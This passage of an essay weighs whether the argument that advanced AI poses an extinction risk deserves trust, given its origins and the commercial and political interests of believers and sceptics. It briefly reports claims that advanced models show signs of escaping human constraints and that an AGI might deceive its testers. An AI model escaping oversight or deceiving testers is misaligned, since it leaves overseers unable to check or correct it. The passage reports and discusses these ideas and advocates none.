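Stuart Russell more plausibly started on his own. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, he and Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded, before Yudkowsky or Bostrom had published anything on the subject. Russell often makes a point close to Wiener's about purposes, using the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Later editions of the textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work, so the two lines of thought eventually met.

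Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, praised Russell's book on the danger, *Human Compatible*, in 2019 and became publicly alarmed in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. So he had known the argument for years before he changed his mind about how soon it might matter.

Each of the three adds some support for the argument, though none is a fully independent source. Their support is like that of a mathematician who checks someone else's proof. Hinton and Bengio also had reason to resist the conclusion, because it meant that their life's work might be dangerous.

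Other experts with the same background reject the argument. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists risk estimates of 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. Since their estimates differ so much, their knowledge of neural networks doesn't settle the question.

The most surprising recent case is an essay on the challenges of governing AI, published in November 2026 by *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Californian libertarianism can't explain why this would appeal to the Party. The essay therefore counts against the second premise, because it shows that the argument can persuade people with very different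 politics. It doesn't show that they came up with the argument themselves, since the intelligence explosion is Good's idea and Chinese officials and scientists have read and discussed the Western literature for years. The Party also has its own reasons to favour stories in which technology needs firm control.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from doubt

Commercial interests are the other common reason people distrust the argument. Bareis and colleagues argue that AI companies raise their own value by talking up AGI, and that warnings about losing control guarantee them attention. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that when companies present AGI as inevitable, they hide that particular firms and investors are choosing to build it.

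That is a good reason to distrust a chief executive who calls a product dangerously powerful and then sells it. But a sales motive can't explain where the fear came from, because Good had no AI company in 1965. The Singularity Institute had no product to sell either, though it depended on donors who believed its work was urgent. Fear is also bad for business when it leads to regulation or frightens customers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a thread that Zeteo reproduced, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. He is only one witness, but his resignation makes a marketing motive less likely.

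People who doubt the risk can also benefit from their position. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as a prominent sceptic about speculative predictions, and Meta stood to lose from strict rules on advanced models. Among other sceptics, LeCun worked at Meta for years and Andreessen invests in AI companies. Researchers who study bias or surveillance compete with AI safety for money and attention, so they have a reason to find extinction implausible, even if they are right about the harms they study.

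Scepticism can also come from habit. Most people expect the future to resemble the past, and AI researchers had seen many grand predictions fail. Many of those asked at the 2006 anniversary conference thought machines would never fully simulate human intelligence. If an unreliable origin were enough to dismiss a belief, we would have to dismiss much scepticism too.

The writers who examine these origins also have loyalties. Torres is a former longtermist who came to see the movement as dangerous. Brennan's defence appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers who examined the sceptics' arguments, works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. Readers can guard against bias from these loyalties by checking each writer's argument.

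Some claims about AGI have support from both sides of the debate over existential risk. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test the safety of a system built for a specific job, but can't properly test one with no defined purpose, such as AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argued that tests can't establish that an AGI is safe, though they were thinking of a machine that might deceive its testers. Gebru and Torres reached a similar conclusion from ordinary engineering, while rejecting nearly everything else the early safety community stood for.
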